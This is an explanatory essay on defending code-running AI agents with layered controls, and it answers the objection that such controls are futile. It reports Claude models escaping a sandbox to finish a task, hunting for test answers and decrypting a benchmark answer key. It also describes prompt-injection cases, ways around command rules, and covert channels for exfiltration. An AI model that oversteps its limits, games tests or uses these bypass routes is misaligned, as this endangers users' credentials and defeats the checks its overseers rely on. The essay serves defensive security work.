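# Defense in Depth Against an Already-Capable AI Agent, and the Objection That Further Restrictions Are Futile

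## Background: agents that run code and the layers placed around them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running commands, reading files or calling online services. Many agents have code execution, meaning they can run programs of their own choosing with whatever permissions their computing environment grants. People who deploy such agents usually put several different controls around them, so that the failure of one control is not enough to allow harm. Security engineers call this defense in depth, and each control a layer. According to the futility objection, extra layers are not worth having because an agent that can already run code can work around any further restrictions.

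Most of the vocabulary needed to assess that objection comes up in a single, rather dull, programming task.

### A coding task from request to result

Anthropic's documentation uses an example to explain how its coding agent, Claude Code, works. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file that handles logins. The model, Claude, first requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and the output shows three failures. It then reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the model ends the session with a short message reporting the fix. Larger tasks can take dozens of such actions.

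The model only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into actions. When the model requests a tool call, ordinary software around it runs the call, appends the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, which is its final answer. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

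Between the request and the execution there is room for a check. The surrounding software can refuse a call, in which case the model receives a rejection message. Anthropic's documentation adds that Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. (The first of these reactions is, of course, the one that worries people.)

Suppose the developer lets the agent edit the project's files and run `npm test`, and nothing else. The test run executes auth.ts, which the agent has just rewritten, so the agent can run any program it is able to write there. A short list of permitted commands therefore does little to restrict what code runs, and the consequences depend on what that code can access.

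### What the running code can reach

By default, a program that a developer starts has the developer's permissions. The test run could therefore read the rest of her home folder, which on many programmers' machines includes a file of keys to the company's cloud account. Such a key is a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to whoever presents it.

A sandbox is an enforced environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits apply to every command the agent launches, including test runners. Sandboxes differ a lot in what they allow. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes Claude Code's sandbox, where programs may read files, may write only within the project folder, and have no network access by default. Under those rules the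 test run could still read the cloud keys but could not send them anywhere.

The ban on network access is a simple case of egress control, which limits what may leave an environment over the network, based on destination, identity, content or volume. A total ban is rarely practical. If a test fails because a library is missing, the agent has to download the library, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it. For the agents its own staff use, OpenAI (2026) allows a list of expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

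The edge of the sandbox is a trust boundary, a line where a system checks requests because the two sides have different permissions. Another trust boundary separates a developer's machine from a project she has just downloaded from a stranger, and Claude Code marks it by asking whether she trusts the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities to Anthropic that took effect before this question. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file during startup, before the question appeared. The boundary was in a sensible place but the check came too late, so Anthropic changed Claude Code to read the project's settings only after the user has answered.

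### Three dangers and three places to defend

A threat model is a description of who or what might cause harm and what access they start with. Anthropic names three sources of danger in its account.

The first is the user. The developer might tell the agent to switch off a security check she finds annoying, approve a destructive command she does not understand, or intend harm. The second is the model, which may do something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognize the benchmark they were running on and decrypt its answer key. Better models do not straightforwardly reduce this danger, because they make fewer blunders but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The third is an outside attacker, who may steer the agent, most often by prompt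 injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, the README file of a library that the project depends on might contain a line addressed to AI agents, and the model may act on it as though the developer had typed it.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts adversaries by their access to the agent: some can only tamper with material it might retrieve, some can feed it input directly, and some have reached its internals, such as its memory. This is useful for cataloguing attacks, but it leaves out a model that escapes its sandbox to finish the job it was given, since no attacker is involved. That is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's list here.

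The same account describes defenses in three places: the environment where the agent runs, the model, and the outside content the agent reads.

Environment defenses include sandboxes, egress controls and the removal of credentials. Their advantage is that they work regardless of motive. If the cloud keys never enter the sandbox, no careless developer, inventive model or attacker can get them out of it.

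Model defenses include training, standing instructions, and classifiers (smaller models that judge a proposed action or a piece of text). They change what the agent tends to do but don't prevent every failure. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the first half of 2026, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The classifier that approves commands on the user's behalf in Claude Code missed about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions, while blocking only 0.4% of harmless commands. These rates are good for a filter but poor for the only defense protecting the cloud keys from an attacker.

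Checking a tool does not check the outside content that comes through it. Software that connects the agent to a code-hosting site can pass every malware scan and still deliver the poisoned README. Defenders can scan the text before it reaches the model, or give the tool narrower permissions, such as read-only access to a database.

The developer can act as a safeguard by approving or refusing each action. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of such requests. That figure alone does not prove inattention, because most requests are presumably harmless. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request the more of them they see, and it responded by building the sandbox, which cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic generally advises containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model's behavior second.

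### Defense in depth and two rules from 1975

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces defense in depth to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through. The people responsible for the Second World War plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", which ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods to a "last ditch" device that would have wrecked the reactor to save its crew. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors and used it to cover both preventing accidents and containing a release of radioactive material.

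Computer security adopted both the idea and the name. An undated paper from the US National Security Agency, *Defense in Depth*, starts from the premise that even the best security products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one. It therefore recommends placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, and says each must present a different obstacle. Two copies of the same filter have the same weaknesses. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists defense in depth among the guidance's recommendations. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent.

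Each layer still has to do its own job, and the standard advice on how to build one dates from 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Two of the principles apply directly to agents.

Least privilege requires every program and user to have only the privileges the job needs. An agent fixing auth.ts needs access to the project folder and the test runner, but not to the cloud keys, the developer's email or the customer database. Saltzer and Schroeder valued this rule mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when the agent isn't assumed to be hostile.

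Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder included startup, recovery and shutdown in this requirement, and a gap at startup let Claude Code run commands from folders the user had not yet trusted. Some tools can also fall outside the checks. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so a tool the developer adds from another company has to enforce its own limits.

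Builders of agents often follow neither rule. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two systems that let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and open outbound connections. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular general-purpose agents and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An attacker who takes over the input processing therefore has the same privileges as the code that enforces the permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classifies known attacks by the principle they violated. It lists a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin as a violation of least privilege, and a takeover of DeepSeek accounts as a violation of complete mediation. Such cases are evidence that a good deal of protection remains unused, but they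 don't show how well the same rules would hold against a much more capable agent.

Layers also differ in what they do about a harm. Some prevent it. Without network access, the test run cannot upload anything. Some detect it. OpenAI's logs record the developer's request, the approvals, the result of each tool call and every connection that the network filter allowed or refused. Others limit how much harm the agent can do, such as a cap on the number of turns. With a cap of two, the agent in the running example would have stopped before it edited anything. Others reverse the harm. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, can restore the old auth.ts, and an administrator can revoke a stolen key.

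Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that good logs could make up for weak barriers, because a clever intruder can erase the record of the intrusion. Layers can also interfere with each other. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This isolation contained the code, but it also prevented customers' security software from inspecting what happened inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, and concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

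### Three kinds of harm

How much any of these layers is worth depends on what happens to the harm once somebody stops the agent.

Say the rewritten auth.ts sends thousands of requests a minute to a login server that the whole company shares, and nobody can sign in. A colleague ends the agent's session and the server recovers. This is session-bound harm: the agent can do it only while it still has access, and it stops when someone cuts that access. (People may have lost an afternoon's work, but the damage does not grow.)

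Portable harm comes from something that the agent or an attacker can take out and use elsewhere, such as a key, a dataset or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's own defenses, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud keys, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs. The test used one well-made prompt, so this figure does not estimate how often such tricks work in general. It does show that the usual warning signs can be of little help, because a legitimate user entered the outsider's instructions and nothing obvious marked them as malicious. Ending the session afterwards would not disable the stolen keys, which would work from any computer until someone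 revoked them.

Durable harm remains after the agent has stopped. Familiar examples are hidden accounts, altered software and destroyed data. A less familiar one is an instruction planted in a file that the agent reads at startup. Claude Code, for example, loads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md every time it starts. If an attacker's instruction gets into that file, each new session loads it along with the developer's own instructions, even for an unrelated task, until somebody notices it and deletes it.

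## The futility objection, premise by premise

The futility objection has a respectable precedent in software security. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, often blogs about vulnerability reports sent to Microsoft. Many of these reports describe an attacker who already has the power that the supposed flaw would give. Chen's usual title for them comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and likens them to claiming to have broken an airtight hatchway by showing what you can do once you are through it.

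### Chen's hatchway posts

Chen's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010), which is about code injection, discusses a report of a critical flaw in a scripting object, a ready-made component that scripts can call. The object's Save method would write to any location on a web server. To exploit this, an attacker first had to find a server that let strangers upload scripts and ran them as SYSTEM, an extremely powerful Windows account. Chen agreed that such a server was vulnerable, but the fault lay with whoever had set it up. Anyone who could run a script there could overwrite files with any other file-writing component, and the ordinary one was better for the purpose because it let the attacker choose what to write. Repairing the Save method would therefore leave the attacker just as powerful.

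Chen used the title again in a January 2024 post about modifying another program's memory. The report concerned a function pointer, a stored address that tells a program which code to run next. Changing the address makes the program run something else. But the finder's code began by opening the victim program with full access rights, which already allow one program to start its own code inside another, so the code didn't need to overwrite the pointer. The finder replied that this step only stood in for a separate bug that would let an attacker write any value anywhere in the victim's memory. Chen answered that an attacker with such a bug could redirect the program by changing many other stored addresses, so the bug to fix was the one that allowed the writes.

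The end of that post weakens the case for citing Chen against extra layers. To make the demonstration work, the finder had quietly switched off Control Flow Guard, a Windows feature that checks where such a pointer leads before the program follows it. When a reader asked about defense in depth, Chen named several such features and called them secondary defenses, which reduce the impact of a vulnerability while Microsoft still fixes the vulnerability itself. So Chen objects to blaming a component for an entry that happened somewhere else, but he doesn't hold that every defense behind the hatchway is useless.

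The question that sorts these cases comes from a January 2023 post: what could an attacker do with the reported issue that they couldn't do without it? Microsoft asked this of someone who had reported an attack that began with the victim running the attacker's program, and the finder did not know. Soon afterward, Microsoft received a report about a script that deletes all of a user's files. Chen responded that the script can delete only what the user already has permission to delete. People keep sending such reports. In July 2026, Chen wrote about one in which an administrator could turn off security settings. He compared the report to calling a lock insecure because it opens from the inside, then noticed that he had already published a post about the same thing.

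### The rule as vendor policy

Microsoft applies the same reasoning in its servicing criteria for Windows, which set out when a reported flaw gets a security update. The company asks whether the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. The policy's security boundaries are trust boundaries, including those between two running programs, around the application sandbox, and around a virtual machine. Microsoft does not count the boundary between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because administrators can already disable security features and uninstall updates.

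The policy has a separate category for defense-in-depth features, including Control Flow Guard and User Account Control, the prompt for approval before a program makes system-wide changes. Microsoft does not promise an update when someone finds a way to bypass one of these features, on the grounds that the bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have broken a boundary or, for example, tricked the user.

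Microsoft's policy only sets out what deserves an urgent repair. A layer that just makes attacks harder may not meet that standard and still be worth building. Microsoft continues to improve many of these features and pays rewards to people who find ways past some of them, which suggests that it doesn't consider them futile.

The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the project that develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, excludes from its threat model anyone who can log into a device as the user or run software with the user's privileges. Such a person can replace the browser's program files, change its configuration, read the user's data and email it away, and no application can offer a serious guarantee against that. The project treats remotely infected machines the same way, because the attacker's code can do whatever the user can. For shared computers, it recommends giving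 each person a separate account, which adds a boundary between users.

### The argument restated for agents

Zechner (2025) raises the futility objection for coding agents in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*. His agent, pi, runs any command with the user's privileges and never asks permission. He calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater", and holds that once an agent can write and run code, "it's pretty much game over". He grants that cutting off the network would keep data from leaving, but says it would make the agent mostly useless, and that there are ways around a list of approved sites. He argues that since everyone ends up running without checks to get work done, an agent may as well make that the default.

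Set out in steps, the general objection is this:

1. The agent can run code.
2. Whoever can run code can obtain any effect that a further restriction blocks.
3. A restriction that the agent can get around prevents no harm.
4. Restrictions have costs.

Therefore, further restrictions are not worth having.

The conclusion follows if preventing harm is the only benefit a restriction can have. The first two premises imply that the agent can get around any further restriction. Together with the third, they imply that the restriction prevents no harm, which leaves only the drawbacks described in the fourth. The argument doesn't apply to layers that aren't meant to block actions, such as a backup kept out of the agent's reach.

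The first premise is true of every agent discussed here, but "can run code" doesn't specify where the code runs or with whose permissions. This makes the second premise ambiguous, and its two readings are easy to confuse. If it means that code can do anything its permissions allow, it is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't apply to a restriction that removes permissions. If it means that code can do anything at all, the objection's conclusion follows, but the premise is false of a program that needs a key it doesn't have and can't get. Whether agents can be kept in that position in practice depends on how well isolation works, which requires evidence.

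The third premise moves from what an agent can do to what will happen. Getting around a restriction may take a hundred attempts, or it may set off an alarm on the third. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, most attacks still failed after a hundred adaptive attempts. An attacker can get around a restriction with that record, but it still stops most attacks. The premise would be true if every agent that could get around a restriction always did so, without extra effort and without being detected, but that claim needs evidence.

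Restrictions do have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. In his remark about the network, Zechner accepts that the restriction would work but objects to its drawbacks. He has therefore given up the second premise for that restriction and needs to weigh its drawbacks against its benefits instead.

### Equivalence, circumvention and growth

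People who call a restriction futile may mean different things. In the equivalence version of the objection, the restriction blocks nothing new because the agent already has permission to produce the same effect by another ordinary route. In the circumvention version, the restriction does block something, but there is a way around it. In the growth version, the restriction may hold today, but agents will soon be able to get around it.

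To establish equivalence, one needs to list the agent's permissions and ask, as Chen does, what the blocked route would add. The agent's skill hardly matters, because a clumsy agent with an unrestricted shell (the command line through which it starts programs) has the same permissions as a brilliant one.

Markus Schaber raised a complication in a reader comment on Chen's *Clicking past the warning that you are about to cross the airtight hatchway* (2022). The post was about a developer tool whose startup files could crash it. The files could already launch any program, and the tool warned users of this before loading one, so Chen judged such a file equivalent to code and the crash uninteresting. Schaber pointed out that some people might inspect the file before installing it, and that they would be more likely to miss an attack hidden in a crash than a plain command. Chen's conclusion about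 permissions still stands, but two routes to the same effect can differ in how visible they are, and closing the less visible one has some value if anybody is watching the other.

The argument that an agent will circumvent a restriction requires an actual route and evidence about the agent. A security researcher who demonstrates a bypass proves that the route exists, but this doesn't show how often a given agent would find it, whether the agent would take it unprompted, or whether anyone would notice the agent on the way. The defender can also close the route once it is known. That isn't an option in cases of equivalence, where the agent is using permissions that somebody meant it to have. Zechner's claim that lists of approved sites have workarounds is a claim about circumvention. It is probably true of many such lists, but it is too general to show that any particular list prevents nothing.

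A growth claim is a forecast, so it requires evidence that agents are getting better at evading a type of restriction faster than defenders are improving it. Even if the forecast is correct, the restriction may still prevent harm in the meantime.

Evidence for one of these claims can be mistaken for evidence for another. In *Reporting on what you could do*, a post from 2020, Chen describes a vulnerability report about an attack that needed administrator rights. The finder defended the report by saying that "obtaining administrator rights is trivial". This is a claim about circumvention, that attackers can easily get past the line separating ordinary users from administrators. Chen replied that it made no difference, because a program can't defend itself against an administrator anyway, which is a claim about equivalence. Both claims could be true, but they call for different repairs. If becoming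 an administrator is easy, the sensible response is to strengthen the line between users and administrators. A commenter made the point by imagining someone who complains that a bank leaves money lying around inside its vault, and adds that nearly all bank robbers get into the vault as one of their first steps.

### Forbidding a tool while leaving the shell

The equivalence version holds for some restrictions that people really use. Suppose the developer who asked for a fix to auth.ts disables a "delete file" tool but leaves the agent an unrestricted shell. The agent can delete the same files with a one-line command or a short script. Since the tool would add nothing to what the agent can already do, disabling it is pointless as a barrier.

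Lists of forbidden commands often fail in the same way, as Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Code. A rule against `git push`, which publishes changes to a shared server, does not match the same command with an option inserted in the middle. Anthropic explains that such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules about files have a similar gap. If the developer forbids reading a file of passwords, the rule applies to Claude's own file tools and the common shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not to a script that opens the file itself. In the running example, the agent could put such a script in auth.ts, and `npm test` would run it.

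The rules can still help against mistakes. An agent tidying up a folder with no intention of evading anyone will usually write the ordinary delete command, so a rule that catches that command gives the developer a chance to say no. Cursor's *Run Modes*, the documentation for a rival coding tool, lists one such protection, which stops the agent from deleting files automatically. It would be a mistake to rely on this protection against an attacker, and a smaller mistake to switch it off because an attacker could get past it.

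Equivalence also depends on which other controls are in place. According to the University of Vermont's August 2026 guidance for its own Claude Code users, the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on shell commands and every program they start, but not on Claude's built-in Read tool, which is covered by the permission rules. If the shell is unrestricted, a rule against reading the password file with the Read tool adds almost nothing. Once a sandbox blocks the shell from reading that file, the same rule blocks the remaining route. Someone who tested each control with the other switched off could conclude that both are useless and discard a combination that works.

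### The 2026 dispute over command allowlists

An allowlist instead names the commands an agent may run without asking, and every other command needs approval. In January 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in how Cursor applied its allowlist. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents and so has an interest in the matter, some commands built into the shell ran without a prompt even when the allowlist was empty. An attacker could plant text in a project that caused the agent to change settings in the background with these commands. When the developer then approved a harmless-looking command, it would run the attacker's code. Cursor fixed the flaw about five months after Pillar reported it and came to describe the allowlist as best-effort. Pillar argued that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment.

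The general criticism is that a command's name doesn't determine its effect. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, written for Pillar, attribute the failure to checking each command in isolation from the context it runs in. Users also weaken their own lists. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a command can start any Python program, so the list permits almost everything, and Chen's question is enough to reject it even without a clever bypass.

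Cursor had already been moving toward isolation. In the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, from early 2026, a user complained that the allowlist no longer had any effect in sandboxed mode. Cursor replied that the sandbox was meant to replace the list, limiting file and network access instead of requiring approval for each command, but agreed that the settings screen was confusing. Another user objected that an agent could still damage the local version history without network access. The objection is sound, because a sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project leaves the project's files unprotected.

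In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user had opened the root of the file system as the project, so the agent could reach every file on the computer. Cursor's staff answered that the workspace is the sandbox's boundary, so the sandbox confines little when the workspace is the whole machine. The user replied by asking about companies that keep all their code in one enormous project.

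In May 2026 Cursor began recommending a mix of controls as the default. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Gomes and McPeak defend the change in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, arguing that people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully. Cursor's July documentation discussed the classifier's errors under the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Cursor still offers the allowlist as an option for people who want predictable behavior with a few trusted commands.

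Hardly anyone in this dispute wanted an unrestricted agent. Pillar wanted to restrict the agent's environment instead of filtering commands by name, while the users who objected also wanted control over what happens inside that environment. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, for the code editor VS Code, treats approvals and sandboxing as separate layers. Approvals determine whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what it can reach even after approval. The case against allowlists is a good reason not to use one as a security boundary, but it gives little support for abandoning such boundaries altogether.

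### Which side of the boundary

Chen's rule applies to an attacker who is already inside, and being inside is always relative to some boundary. For example, a February 2024 post describes a finder who claimed to have turned control of one computer into control of a company's whole network. Chen found this interesting at first because an administrator of one machine has no such power over the others. But the attack worked only if a network administrator had signed into the compromised machine, which gave the attacker the credentials to cross the real boundary between the computers.

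Chromium's policies make the same contrast within a single browser. The project does not try to defend Chrome against code running with the user's full privileges. But *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker can run arbitrary code inside a renderer, the sandboxed process that handles web pages, and sets out the defenses that should still limit the damage. The objection's first premise is true of both attackers, since both can run code. Chromium's engineers regard further restrictions as hopeless against the first attacker but build them against the second, because a boundary still separates the renderer from the rest of the browser.

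The agent fixing auth.ts can be inside one security boundary and outside another. It can already rewrite any file in the project, so forbidding one editing command doesn't protect those files. But if the customer database is on another server and requires a credential the agent has no way to obtain or use, the agent is still outside the database's boundary, and Chen's rule is no reason to leave the database unprotected.

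## Running code is not the same as having authority

The futility objection's second premise is that anyone who can run code can obtain any effect that a further restriction blocks. The agent fixing auth.ts can write the standard one-line command to delete records from the customer database, but that doesn't mean the database server will carry it out.

### Ability, authority and intent

An agent's ability is what it knows how to do, and its authority is what the systems around it will let it do. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how programmers divide software into compartments, supplies vocabulary for defining authority exactly. A subject is whatever does the computing, such as a running program. An object is anything a system protects as a unit, such as a file or a network connection. A permission is an action that a subject may perform on an object, such as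 reading or writing it.

An agent's authority consists of what its own permissions allow plus what it can get other programs to do. A program with no permission to write to a file still has authority to change it if another program will make the change when asked.

Code execution lets an agent combine its permissions in any way it can think of. It doesn't give the agent access to anything new, unless something the agent can already access, such as a password, grants access to something else.

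Intent is what the agent, or the person steering it, is trying to bring about. An agent can intend to delete the database and be able to write the command, but have no authority over the server. A badly written cleanup script that the developer runs as an administrator has a lot of authority, very little ability and no intent, and it can still wipe the disk. The second premise is about authority, but the usual evidence for it is a demonstration of ability.

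### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most operating systems grant permissions by account, so `npm test` can open the developer's cloud keys. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program's permissions come from whoever started it and apply to everything it does, without the program having to specify which one it is using.

OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people control through messaging apps, has a great deal of ambient authority. Its default agent is Zechner's pi. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, a paper by IBM researchers, examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 and found that it typically runs with the user's privileges, with no sandbox around the main session by default. OpenClaw can therefore edit its own program and settings, including the settings that turn on its defenses.

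Ambient authority can do damage without anyone breaking in. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and chose it for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the output overwrote the billing records.

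Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Making it check for the name of the billing file would have left every other sensitive file in the folder exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

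One of the two systems the IBM team tested, an assistant that investigates problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, is a modern confused deputy. A stranger with permission only to read a project and file reports could hide instructions in an empty link, which is invisible on the displayed page. When the project's owner tagged the report for the assistant, the assistant read the hidden text and acted on it with its own access. Its developers told the testers that an owner who applies the tag consents to anything the agent then does. This is a strange notion of consent, because the owner couldn't see the instructions.

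A list of an agent's own permissions can understate its authority. Anyone who claims the agent can't reach the customer database has to consider every program that takes requests from the agent and has access to the database.

### The confinement problem

A program can also pass information across a boundary without opening anything forbidden. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure it can't send the data to the program's owner. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can send one bit at a time by opening or closing a file that another program keeps checking. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from the slowdowns. Lampson called this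 last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, where the confined program may not call any other program. He rejects it as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His alternative is to let the customer specify in advance what goes into each channel, for example by computing the bill from published prices. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate, as when restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits.

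Lampson also doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. This gives the futility objection some support, since perfect confinement is probably impossible for a program that does useful work. But the second premise is true only if the agent can obtain *any* effect, and a few dozen bits are not much. A short password might fit through such a channel, but a customer database would take a very long time. The channel also needs a receiver, and it can only carry information out, not delete anything.

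### One shell in four environments

Suppose the same model, with the same abilities, gets the same shell and the same task in four places. The first is the developer's laptop, with no sandbox. The second is a container that holds the company's keys. A container is a packaged environment that has its own files and processes but shares the host operating system's kernel. The third is a virtual machine without those keys. The fourth is a computer with no network connection.

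| Environment | Files it can reach | Network it can reach | Credentials it can use | Can it delete records from the customer database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop, no sandbox | Everything her account can open | Anything the laptop can connect to, including company servers | Her cloud keys and saved logins | Yes, if any of those logins allows it |
| Container with credentials inside | The project and whatever else is in the container | Everything, unless somebody has set limits | The keys placed inside | Yes, if the keys and the network rules allow it |
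| Virtual machine without credentials | The project folder shared with it | A short list of approved addresses | None for the database | Only by breaking out, or through an outside program that acts for it |
| Disconnected machine | Whatever somebody copied onto it | Nothing | None that work from there | Not from there |

The disconnected machine comes close to Lampson's total isolation and has the same drawback. The developer wants her repaired auth.ts back. If she copies it to the company's login server, the agent's code will run there with the server's permissions, so somebody still has to check the file first.

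In the first two rows, the second premise is true of many things. The third row depends on whether a boundary can hold when hostile code is already running behind it, and software engineers have worked on that problem since long before agents existed.

### Splitting OpenSSH in two

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer remotely. It used to handle each connection with superuser privileges, meaning full control of the machine, so a programming error could give that control to a stranger who had not logged in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) describes how Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the program into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child process.

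The child handles all data from the network. Before login it has no special privileges and can see only an empty folder, in which it can't create files. When it needs more, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor keeps a list of the requests that are valid at each stage of the login, allows some of them only once, and shuts down if it receives one that isn't on the list. For example, the child never gets the server's private key. It sends the monitor the data to sign and gets back a signature. An attacker who takes over the child can run any code there but still can't read the key without also compromising the monitor or the operating system. The second premise is therefore false as a claim about all code everywhere.

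After the split, 67.7% of the lines of code ran without special privileges, counting the outside libraries that OpenSSH uses. The work changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Provos and colleagues also reviewed five serious flaws, some of them unknown when they built the monitor, and the split would have kept attackers from gaining superuser privileges through any of them.

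They estimated from the line count that two thirds of future errors would not lead to extra privileges, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The five flaws are better evidence. The design still relies on the operating system's own interface being secure, and a compromised child process could still open connections to other machines on the local network. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

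### What browsers do about a hijacked page

Browsers have a harder version of the same problem, since they run code from strangers all day long. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, a paper from 2008, assume that an attacker knows an unpatched flaw in the browser and can get the user to visit a malicious page. Chromium's later addition, Site Isolation, starts from a similar assumption. With both in place, an attack on a desktop computer goes roughly like this:

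1. The user opens the page. The rendering engine, the part of the browser that interprets web pages, processes it in a separate process inside a sandbox.
2. The page exploits a flaw in the engine, and the attacker can now run any code in that process.
3. The code tries to open the user's files. Windows refuses, because Chromium has stripped the process of nearly all its access rights.
4. The code turns to the privileged part of the browser, which handles files and network connections. That part lets it upload only files that the user has picked in a dialog box, and saves downloads only to a designated folder.
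5. The code asks for the cookies that keep the user logged in to her bank. The privileged part refuses, because it has reserved this process for the attacker's own site.

The fifth step was missing in 2008. Barth and colleagues deliberately left other websites unprotected, because isolating them would have broken too many existing pages. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could collect the cookies for every site and read all the passwords saved in the browser.

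To estimate how much the rest of the design would help, Barth and colleagues worked out which part of Chromium would have been affected by each of the 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox could limit the damage. Eleven would have been in the privileged part. Eight of those came from failing to check inputs before passing them to the operating system, a problem that further sandboxing was unlikely to fix. This was a hypothetical exercise using other browsers' flaws, and Barth and colleagues acknowledge that counting flaws is an imperfect measure.

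In one real case, they learned after building the sandbox that a library for reading XML files let a malicious page request material it had no right to access. Nobody had designed the privileged part of the browser with that flaw in mind, but it still blocked the requests for files on the user's disk. It did not block the requests for pages on other websites.

By 2019 that gap mattered much more. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) argues that it was no longer safe to handle pages from different sites in the same process, because people kept far more private data on websites and attacks such as Spectre could read a process's memory through side effects of how the processor works, without a browser bug. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that Chrome can limit each rendering process to a single site, even when a page displays another site in a frame. The privileged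 browser process also checks requests so that a hijacked renderer can't get another site's data. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, site isolation became the default for all sites on desktop computers in Chrome 67, and on Android in Chrome 77 for sites that users log in to.

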